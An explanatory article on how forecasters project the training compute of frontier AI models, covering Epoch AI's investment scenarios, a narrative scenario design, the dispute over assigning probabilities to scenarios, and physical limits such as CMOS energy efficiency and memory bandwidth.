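# Scenario methods for forecasting frontier AI training compute

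## What is training compute, and why forecast it with scenarios?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence model. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, while processing a large body of text, images or other data. Training compute excludes inference, which is the computation the model does for its users afterwards. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip or a cluster of chips performs these operations, in operations per second. Because the quantities are so large, forecasters write them in powers of ten. For example, 5e26 FLOP means a 5 followed by 26 zeros.

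Models trained with more compute have on the whole performed better, so the size of future training runs is evidence of what future models will be able to do. The EU AI Act also uses a training compute threshold of 1e25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres. Its report *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that over 200 notable models will exceed 1e26 FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold, by the start of 2030. Forecasts of training compute mostly concern frontier training runs, the largest of their time. Such a run needs a building, a power supply and reserved chip production, all of which must be arranged years ahead.

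### The compute identity

Four factors fix the training compute of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of the cluster's peak FLOP/s that the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large distributed runs at around 30–50%.

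Take Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, one H100-hour being an hour's work by one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that came out in 2022. A hundred thousand chips would supply that in 102 days and two hundred thousand in 51; the total is the same. In seconds it comes to 8.9e11 chip-seconds. The H100's peak rate with 8-bit numbers, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2e15 operations a second. At full speed the run would therefore have performed 1.75e27 FLOP. At 30% utilisation it performed 5.3e26, close to the figure of about 5e26 that Epoch AI publishes for the model. (The same chip serves as a yardstick for mixed fleets: a capacity in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would supply it.)

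The number format matters as much as the utilisation. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the H100's peak with 16-bit numbers is about half its 8-bit peak. At 16 bits, the same chip-hours would reach 5e26 FLOP only at 57% utilisation, which is higher than is usual for large runs. The institute counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so some of the historical growth in FLOP reflects a move to less precise arithmetic.

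Where a developer publishes the size of the model and of its dataset, one can skip the hardware and count the operations directly. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes twice as many. That makes six in all, and for a dense language model that sees its data once:

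training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 3.8e25 FLOP, which by this rule corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch prefers this method whenever it has the details, because it doesn't have to guess utilisation.

### The largest known run

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in the summary of findings on Epoch AI's site in September 2026, and the latest entries in Epoch AI's *Publications*, which run to 18 November 2026, give no larger estimate. Larger runs may have gone unreported, because the developers of the closed models of 2026 do not disclose their training compute. These models include Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch AI's capabilities index in November. If the frontier had kept growing at 5x a year after Grok 4, a run of about 4e27 FLOP would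 be due by now, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has completed one.

Even the Grok 4 figure rests largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as "often vague". When developers disclose less than that, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to infer a new model's compute from its score. When Epoch AI tested the method on held-out models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0e24. Forecasters most need estimates for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but Epoch AI does not apply the method to them because their scores may relate to training compute differently.

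The database entries carry confidence labels with rough 90% intervals: a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Epoch AI's example of a speculative entry is GPT-4, for which it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training duration. A single point at the top of a chart can therefore be wrong by more than a year's growth, though the trend through many points is more reliable.

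The size of a company's fleet is a poor substitute for the missing figures, because a fleet can grow without the largest training run growing in proportion. OpenAI, the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

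### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in all. For AI models in general, Epoch AI finds slightly slower growth of 4.4x a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to increased spending. In an earlier analysis, with data to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended 4–5x a year as the baseline for future growth before any allowance for bottlenecks.

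The identity shows where such growth can come from, and Epoch AI has measured the parts separately for frontier models from 2018 on.

| Quantity | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x |

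The first three medians multiply to about 3.6x, somewhat below the direct measurement. The gap comes from missing data, because developers report different details for different models. For models with all three figures available, the combined trend is 4.27x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation has contributed little, rising by perhaps 1.1x a year in a sample of only 22 models, and the institute left it out of the split.

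A single trend line combines these parts and hides that each has its own limit. Training time is the clearest case. Chips and training methods improve during a run, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake one who started earlier, and beyond a certain run length it is better to wait. Epoch AI estimates that length at 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. Frontier runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020 and on that trend would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stops contributing and nothing replaces it, compute growth falls from 5x a year to about 3.6x, and the shortfall would compound to a factor of 2.7 by 2030. Developers might instead make up the difference by adding chips faster, which would increase demand for chips and electricity. The past trend alone is not enough to tell which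 will happen, so a forecaster has to state an assumption. A scenario is a description of one possible future with its assumptions stated.

### Four kinds of statement about future compute

Published figures for 2030 training compute include different kinds of claims, and readers who confuse them can see contradictions that don't exist.

A trend projection extends past growth into the future. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, measures how a quantity has grown, examines the causes, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it won't. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much training compute as the leading models did when the report was written. Growth of that size takes 4.3 years at 5x a year and five years at 4x. The projection holds only while investment keeps growing. Epoch AI names the most credible causes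 of a departure from the trend: a turn in investor sentiment or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of a substantial part of research.

A feasible ceiling is an estimate of the largest training run that the available inputs would permit. For example, Epoch AI found that runs of around 2e29 FLOP are likely possible by 2030. Such an estimate can be correct even if nobody trains a model that large. Treating it as a prediction also assumes that some company will want to pay for the run.

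Conditional scenarios have the form "if this, then that". Epoch AI wrote three for its projection of model counts. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters they are already building, and investment levels off at $30 billion for the largest cluster of 2030. The median scenario extends past trends to a $200 billion cluster. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that widespread automation is imminent, and the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion. Epoch AI calls the conservative and aggressive scenarios plausible extremes and gives neither a probability. It draws 80% intervals around each path to cover uncertainty about chip prices, run length and the spread of compute among models. These intervals don't measure how likely the scenario is.

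Only a probability forecast puts a number on whether something will happen. One example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question on whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP, about twice the Grok 4 estimate, before 1 June 2027. In December 2025, the consensus in the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was 81% for a U.S. developer and 55% for a non-U.S. one. The main strength of such a forecast is that it can be scored. This one is scored using the developer's own statement or, if there is none, an Epoch AI estimate, whatever its confidence label. A model trained with 8e26 FLOP could therefore resolve the question as "yes" if a speculative estimate put it above the threshold. This means the forecasters are predicting partly the training runs and partly what Epoch AI will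 publish about them.

### Three branches

The three investment scenarios differ in how much money goes into a cluster and how many models developers train. All three assume that hardware price-performance will keep improving at roughly its past rate. This is a reasonable simplification for a forecast to 2030. Over a longer period the hardware itself may change, so it helps to divide the possibilities by the source of growth.

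In the extrapolation branch, known technology keeps improving until a physical or supply limit stops it. The largest known AI data centre today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. This growth comes from more and better chips of a kind that factories already make. Industry roadmaps, which are published schedules of the performance an industry expects or aims to reach, mostly describe this branch.

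The new-principle branch covers futures in which the limits change because of computing hardware that uses a known scientific principle but is not yet mass-produced. One example is superconducting logic, which uses circuits that carry current without resistance at very low temperatures. Researchers have built such circuits for decades, but nobody manufactures them on the scale a frontier training run would need. A forecaster can describe what the technology would do but must guess whether and when it will arrive.

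In the unforeseen-discovery branch, the future depends on a discovery or event that the forecaster cannot describe in advance, so any example has to come from the past. Each of OpenAI's GPT models had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Someone extending that pattern in 2023 would not have expected GPT-5 to break it, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports it did. Such a surprise can lower training compute as well as raise it.

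Each branch needs different evidence. Engineering data and order books are relevant to the extrapolation branch, while laboratory results and the history of earlier technologies are relevant to the new-principle branch. For discoveries that nobody foresees, the only evidence is how often past surprises occurred and how large they were.

All the hardware in the extrapolation branch depends on a few physical inputs, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes. AI chips are processors that do many calculations in parallel, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all the leading ones. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory into one AI chip. In CoWoS, TSMC's version, the two lie side by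 side on a thin layer of silicon. Electricity needs are given in gigawatts because one chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a million chips need a gigawatt, excluding cooling.

Each input has its own lead time, the delay between deciding to build capacity and first using it. Epoch AI estimates a lead time of about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre. The input that runs out first is the binding constraint, and it sets the size of the largest training run. The binding constraint can change quickly. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the major bottleneck in AI chip supply from late 2024 to early 2025, but by the end of 2025 the tightest input was probably memory.

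## How is a scenario forecast of training compute built?

The input that limits training compute can change within about a year, so a forecaster can't be confident which one will limit the largest run of 2030. Forecasters use scenarios to account for this uncertainty. In each scenario, they assume how every input will change and calculate the resulting training compute, then repeat the calculation with other defensible assumptions.

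Herman Kahn, an American strategist, brought the word "scenario" from film and theatre into planning in the 1950s, while studying nuclear war at the RAND Corporation. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to the points where a decision could change the outcome. They started from a "surprise-free" projection, in which current trends continue, and worked out variations on it. Many compute forecasts still use this structure, with a central trend and variations above and below it.

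### The procedure

The forecaster first defines the quantity to forecast and sets the date. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, forecasts the largest training run that any developer completes in a given year, including runs for models that are never released. Epoch AI forecasts the number of publicly known models above a compute threshold, so a secret run of 1e28 FLOP would change only the Centre's quantity. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3.

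The forecaster next lists the drivers, starting with those in the compute identity: chips, speed, utilisation and time. The number of chips depends on money, electricity, packaging and memory. The forecaster can stop breaking down a driver once there is data to estimate it.

Some of these drivers are nearly settled by the time anyone makes the forecast. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s, put much of his effort into separating these drivers from the uncertain ones. He used the example of the Ganges, where heavy rain in the upper basin will cause a flood downstream within days. Shell's planners reasoned that demand for oil was growing fast while the exporting countries had less and less reason to pump more, and they warned managers of a price shock before it happened in 1973. People retell the case because the warning came true, so it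 is weak evidence of how often the method works.

Current construction is an early indicator of future training compute. Capacity takes about two years to build, so most of what will run in late 2028 must already be under way. How much companies will spend in 2028 on capacity for 2030 is still uncertain.

The open drivers with the largest effect become the branches. Epoch AI divides the future by how much developers invest and how many of them train large models, while the Centre divides it by political events and AI capabilities. The scheme with branches for extrapolation, new principles and unforeseen discoveries divides it by the source of growth. Forecasters can assign probabilities to the branches later only if the branches don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. A scheme without a branch for unforeseen discoveries would leave out futures that nobody has thought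 of.

For each branch, the forecaster then assigns values to the drivers and multiplies them to get training compute in FLOP. The last step is to name early signs of which branch is under way. For example, if a developer broke ground on a cluster costing far more than $30 billion, that would be evidence against Epoch AI's conservative scenario well before the cluster trained anything. Outsiders can observe this sign. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, whereas a developer can keep the size of a training run secret.

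### Epoch AI's model counts

Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast has six inputs. Three of them, investment in the largest cluster, hardware price-performance and training time, determine the compute used in the largest training run each year. The other three, the number of notable models, the number near the frontier and the historical spread of compute across models, convert that figure into a count of models.

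The calculation of the largest run is easy to reproduce. Epoch AI starts from a cluster that cost about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. In 2023, an H100 with its share of servers and networking cost between $24,000 and $48,000 and achieved roughly 5e14 FLOP/s in training. At a price in the middle of that range, one dollar bought about 1.5e10 FLOP/s. Price-performance improves by 1.3x a year in the median case, so by the start of 2025 one dollar bought 2.2e10 FLOP/s. Running $3 billion of this hardware for 100 days performs 5.6e26 FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6e26 FLOP.

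For 2030, the median inputs are a $200 billion cluster, price-performance 3.7 times higher than in 2025, and a run of about 184 days. Multiplying them gives 2.6e29 FLOP. The same calculation gives 4e28 FLOP for the conservative scenario's $30 billion cluster and 1.3e30 FLOP for the aggressive scenario's $1 trillion cluster. The aggressive figure is more than six times the size of the run that Epoch AI had found likely to be possible by 2030.

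Epoch AI describes the median scenario as a continuation of the past trend of 4.6x a year, but the scenario's published inputs grow more slowly. At the historical rate of tripling every year, a $3 billion investment would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028. If the largest cluster reaches $200 billion only in 2030, the compute used in the largest run grows by about 3.4x a year.

Part of the gap comes from a check on electricity. Each input in a draft of the forecast looked reasonable by itself, but Epoch AI found that all the training runs together would need too much power. In the median scenario, they added up to about five times the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI therefore cut the cost of the largest 2030 cluster by a third in the median scenario, from about $300 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, from about $2 trillion. After the cut, training in the median scenario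 needs around 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of what most projections give for all AI uses. Training in the aggressive scenario still needs 700 gigawatts, about as much as the highest projection Epoch AI found for all AI uses. Epoch AI calls that "plausible but unlikely".

Epoch AI uses the size of the largest training run to estimate how many models exceed a compute threshold in a given year. It takes the historical distribution of training compute, expressed as fractions of the largest run, and adjusts it so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. It then draws as many models from the distribution as the scenario assumes for that year and counts those above the threshold.

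| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the frontier | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 1e28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

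The number of notable models with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. In the aggressive scenario, Epoch AI attributes the whole fall to late reporting and assumes that the 25% annual growth of 2010–2021 continues. It assumes 18% annual growth in the median scenario, while in the conservative one the annual total rises by three or four models each year. The three scenarios therefore differ partly because Epoch AI interprets the same incomplete data differently in each.

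The most important input depends on the year. For counts above 1e26 FLOP, the number of models near the frontier matters a lot at first but little by 2030, when 1e26 is far below the frontier. The shape of the distribution matters throughout. Using data from 2010 instead of 2017, two years with unusually different distributions, can change the count by a factor of two. Epoch AI still uses the same distribution in all three scenarios, because readers can interpret a sum of money more easily than the shape of a histogram.

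Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high compute thresholds, and missed by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, the average miss was 8.5. These are decent results for a period in which large language models came to dominate the field. However, Epoch AI extrapolated the trend in training compute directly in this test, rather than building it up from investment and hardware. The test therefore supports the trend behind the median scenario but doesn't show whether the conservative and aggressive scenarios are the right distance from it.

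### How the count compares so far

On the median path, about 10 models should have exceeded 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2026. A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 has 33 models above 1e25, but only two have estimates above 1e26: Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate of 1.5e26 is speculative. Grok 4 became the third in July. Eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, and the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 6.4e25, is imprecise enough that the model could be above or below 1e26.

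Three is therefore a minimum for the summer of 2025, and because the leading developers have been silent since then, any later count is a minimum too. A published count well above 10 at the start of 2027 would rule out the conservative scenario, but a count below 10 would not confirm it, since developers may have trained many more such models whose compute nobody outside can estimate.

The size of the largest run is easier to compare with the forecast. On the median path, the first models above 1e27 FLOP appear in 2026, a year after the first above 1e26. The largest known run is still Grok 4, at half that size. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in the autumn of 2025 that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before developers refine the model.) He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips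 at the start of 2025 and that a run of this size would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and for a time it could get comparable gains at a small fraction of the cost by training models to reason.

Epoch AI's six inputs leave out this choice between a larger run and other uses of the same chips, but Kumar and Manning (2025) include it in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assume that the compute available for all AI work grows by about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4x and 6.3x. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in past years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of training compute. The largest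 run's share varies between simulations because in past years it has ranged from about a tenth to a half of all training compute.

Their median forecast is 81 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148. Epoch AI's median path reaches 80 about a year earlier. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both depend on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so an error in the database would affect both.

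### A narrative design

Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations worked in the opposite order, first writing year-by-year accounts of possible futures and then deriving the training compute from them.

The team used morphological analysis, a method that builds scenarios by combining the possible states of many factors. It began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine, chosen to be as causally independent as possible. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether the United States, the EU, China and other countries, at least 20 in all, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Each parameter is either true or false, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team went through pairs and triplets of parameters and removed the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible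 or irrelevant. For example, it dropped a state-led arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would see too little reason to race. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines.

Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts. The scenario's arms race originally led to acute conflict, but after reviewers argued that a long standoff was also possible, the team wrote both endings.

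Chip supply, the exhaustion of training data, a global economic crisis and a disruption of Taiwan's chip factories were among the 25 parameters, but none is among the nine core parameters. The team classified them as "upstream" causes that act through the core parameters. This suits readers interested in treaties and misuse, but in a compute forecast the inputs most likely to limit a training run enter only where the story mentions them, or as a general reason for growth to slow.

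The forecast starts from Grok-3, which the Centre treats as the largest run completed in 2024. Compute initially grows by 2.5x a year in the storylines called Plateau, by 3x to 3.25x in three intermediate groups, and by 3.5x in those called Take-off. The growth rate is then multiplied each year by 0.7 in Plateau and 0.9 in Take-off. If one applies that factor to the yearly multiplier from 2026 on, the largest run of the year reaches about 1.7e29 FLOP in 2030 in Take-off, while in Plateau it peaks at 2.5e27 FLOP in 2027 and then shrinks. Events in the storylines also change these curves. A serious AI accident in 2028 slows training in one group, and an invasion of Taiwan slows it in another.

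Even the fastest path begins well below the measured growth of 5x a year. The Centre took its upper bounds from Epoch AI's study of feasible training runs and from the AI 2027 project's compute forecast, in which the leading company's compute grows by 3.4x a year. Because the Centre based its range on these estimates, its agreement with Epoch AI about 2030 adds little support to either forecast. The Centre advises readers to compare the paths with one another and put less weight on any single figure.

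### The dispute over probabilities

The Centre considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, and Epoch AI doesn't give likelihoods either. Critics of the practice object that detailed stories seem more probable than they are, and that nobody can score a scenario that has no probability.

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail to a scenario can make professional forecasters judge it more likely. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations that year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second scenario cannot be more probable than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as a suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the scenario with the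 invasion and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

Readers can make the same mistake with compute scenarios. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investment stalls, few developers stay near the frontier, and the number of models grows slowly. Epoch AI concedes in a note that low investment together with high concentration "isn't necessarily likely" and that it chose the pair because it gives the lowest counts. If each of the three inputs had a one in ten chance of turning out this low, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a thousand if they were independent and one in ten if they always moved together. A reader who sees only the finished scenario can't tell which figure is closer.

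Another complaint is that scenarios are hard to score. The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. Forecasters gave an 81% chance to a U.S. training run of 1e27 FLOP before June 2027, which will score 0.04 if the run takes place and 0.66 if it doesn't. A forecast of "about 10, 30 or 80 models" can't be scored this way because it gives no probabilities. Almost any count between 10 and 80 would be compatible with it, and a count outside that range would not show how wrong the forecaster had been.

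Scenario planners reply that scoring does not measure what scenarios are for. Wack wanted to change how Shell's managers understood the oil market, so that they would recognise a crisis when it began. The Centre similarly wants policymakers to think through each path and the decisions that lead to it, which they may not do if one path is labelled more probable than another. Planners also doubt that anyone can justify a probability when the outcome depends on choices that governments and companies have yet to make.

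Climate scientists argued over whether scenarios should carry probabilities in 2001, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change issued emissions scenarios without them. Stephen Schneider objected that users would then supply their own probabilities, with less knowledge than the scientists who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, answered that probabilities for social choices are not like probabilities in natural science and would give a false impression of knowledge. Schneider's point is hard to avoid for anyone who has to act on the scenarios. A utility that builds a power station for the median scenario rather than the aggressive one has implicitly weighted the two.

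Epoch AI's aggressive scenario is based partly on probability forecasts. Epoch AI set the share of models near the frontier at 18% mainly to match an earlier survey of its staff, whose 90th-percentile forecasts averaged 25 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026. In March 2025, it also asked 13 staff members for medians and for 10th and 90th percentiles of investment and of the number of models near the frontier, and chose paths that roughly matched the average answers. Publishing those percentiles beside each scenario would have taken little extra work. The Centre would find it harder to add probabilities, because its scenarios do not cover everything that could happen and so their probabilities would not add up to one. It left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, and says it did so because misuse matters more for policy, "not because it is unlikely".

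Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement have given mixed results. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people who worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that after specialists on Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios for those countries, the probabilities they assigned to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The experts most open to different views inflated their probabilities most. Neither study concerned training compute, but together they suggest using scenarios to notice assumptions and widen ranges that are too narrow, and assigning probabilities to measurable outcomes rather than to the scenarios themselves. One such outcome is the number of models above 1e26 FLOP at the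 end of 2028, for which Kumar and Manning published an interval.

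## How far can known technology be extrapolated before it meets physical limits?

Some physical limits on extrapolating known technology apply to a single chip, and others to the number of chips that can usefully work on one model. Researchers have estimated most of these limits, but at least one published bound has already proved far too low.

### Energy per operation

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, and physics sets a minimum on that heat whenever a computation discards information. Suppose a circuit resets a bit to 0, whatever value it held before. Two possible states become one, so the circuit's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must absorb heat of at least kT ln 2 at temperature T. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published this result in 1961. At room temperature,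 about 300 kelvin, it gives

minimum heat per erased bit = 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9e-21 joules

One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5e20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly converts this to FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases 8, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3e19 FLOP per joule, while chips in 2025 performed about 1e13.

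Today's transistors will stop improving long before that point. Nearly all processors use CMOS, which builds logic from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the minimum energy CMOS needs for a single 4-bit operation by adding up the energy used by each part of the operation.

A transistor that used only Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit would keep losing the bit to thermal noise. A reliable transistor needs ten to a hundred times as much energy, and CMOS circuits lose nearly all of it as heat at every switch. Ho and colleagues use a range of 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules per switch. Each operation takes many switches. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so one operation takes at least 30 switches. The control circuits around the multiplier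 could raise that to 3,000.

Each switch also charges a wire, which takes energy equal to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, even as transistors shrank. Designers could save a lot of energy by lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts, but at very low voltages a transistor's "on" and "off" currents become hard to tell apart. Ho and colleagues take 0.1 volts as the lowest practical value.

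If every range is set to its geometric midpoint, the switches use 5.2e-17 joules per operation and the wires use 5.5e-17, so one joule would power about 9e15 operations. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times. In most draws, one of the two energies is much larger than the other, which lowers the typical result to 4.7e15 operations per joule. At that efficiency, each operation gives off as much heat as 74,000 bit erasures at Landauer's bound.

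A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the same estimate for 16-bit numbers is 2.9e14 FLOP per joule. The H100 reaches 1.4e12, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. According to Epoch AI, the efficiency of AI training chips grew by 1.28x a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, chips would reach the estimated limit about 22 years after the H100's release, around 2044.

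Epoch AI puts the full power demand of one H100, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, at 1,700 watts, so a gigawatt would power about 590,000 of them. In a nine-month training run at 40% utilisation, they would perform 5.6e27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. At the CMOS limit, the same gigawatt would yield about 1.2e30 FLOP.

The limit also sets a minimum price for computation. Ho and colleagues compared the 2023 price of an H100, about $30,000, with the roughly $3,000 of electricity it would use over five years. If chips became a hundred times cheaper per operation without becoming more energy-efficient, the electricity would cost ten times as much as the hardware, and further cuts in chip prices would do little to reduce the total cost.

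All of this applies to chips that compute digitally with electric charge and discard the energy used in each switching event. Hardware that recovers the energy, or computes in some other way, could go below the CMOS floor.

### Transistor size

Much of the past gain in efficiency came from smaller transistors. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk describes two limits on shrinking them further. As a transistor gets smaller, the energy needed to switch it falls towards the energy of random thermal motion, and eventually that motion would switch the transistor on and off. The essay cites an estimate that silicon reaches this point, probably by 2030, when the gate (the part that controls the current) is 4–5 nanometres long. The other limit is in manufacturing, because factories print circuits with light, which cannot resolve details much smaller than half its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chaired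 the chip industry's roadmap, expected printing to reach its limit around 2029.

The names of manufacturing processes are misleading about how close these limits are. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues report that the 2022 industry roadmap projects this distance will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037, although they think physics would allow a much smaller distance. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit on a chip. Peak FLOP/s per chip has been growing by 1.41x a year, so fifteen years of shrinking would provide about the same gain as sixteen months of growth at that rate.

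Chip designers can also add speed by stacking transistors in layers, specialising circuits for matrix arithmetic or using shorter number formats. The Asterisk essay projected at least a tenfold gain in density by 2030 from new packaging and three-dimensional designs. Even if chips stopped getting faster, training compute would keep growing. Losing the 1.41x a year from faster chips would slow growth from 5x a year to about 3.5x, as long as developers kept adding chips and lengthening runs at the old pace.

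### Memory bandwidth

The H100 can perform about 1e15 multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, but it can move only 3.35e12 bytes a second to and from its memory. To compute at full speed, it has to perform about 299 steps for every byte it moves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out when training meets that condition.

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes n³ steps. With good caching, the chip uses each number it loads many times, so it moves only 3n² bytes for the two inputs and the result. It therefore does n/3 steps per byte, and an H100 stays busy when n is at least about 900. The matrices in large language models are typically around 10,000 wide or more, so memory becomes a bottleneck mainly when developers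 cut them into small pieces to spread them over many chips.

The 2023 Asterisk essay included a scenario with a much tighter limit. Over the previous 20 years, peak memory bandwidth had risen 30-fold, while peak processor FLOP/s had risen 90,000-fold. According to the essay, a model that took six months to train at 60% utilisation would spend about two and a half of those months moving data. If developers let that time double at most, and memory kept improving at the same rate, compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040.

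A ceiling is easier to test than most scenarios, because a single larger training run refutes it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model when the essay appeared, took about 2e25 FLOP. Its estimate for Grok 4, which came out two years later, is 25 times as large. The GPT-4 figure is speculative, but even if the true figure were eight times higher, the Grok 4 estimate would still be more than three times as large. Llama 3.1 is a firmer starting point because Meta published the details, and Grok 4 took about 13 times as much compute.

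The essay wrongly assumed that the memory bandwidth available to a training run would grow only as fast as that of a single device. At the historical rate, the bandwidth of one device would grow by 30^(7/20) = 3.3 times between 2023 and 2030, and by 30^(17/20) = 18 times by 2040, almost the same as the essay's limits on compute. But every chip in a real cluster comes with its own memory, so ten times as many chips have ten times the bandwidth. The essay considered buying more chips but dismissed it on the ground that a longer training run needs more transfers to and from memory, yet more chips turned out to be the largest source of growth in training compute.

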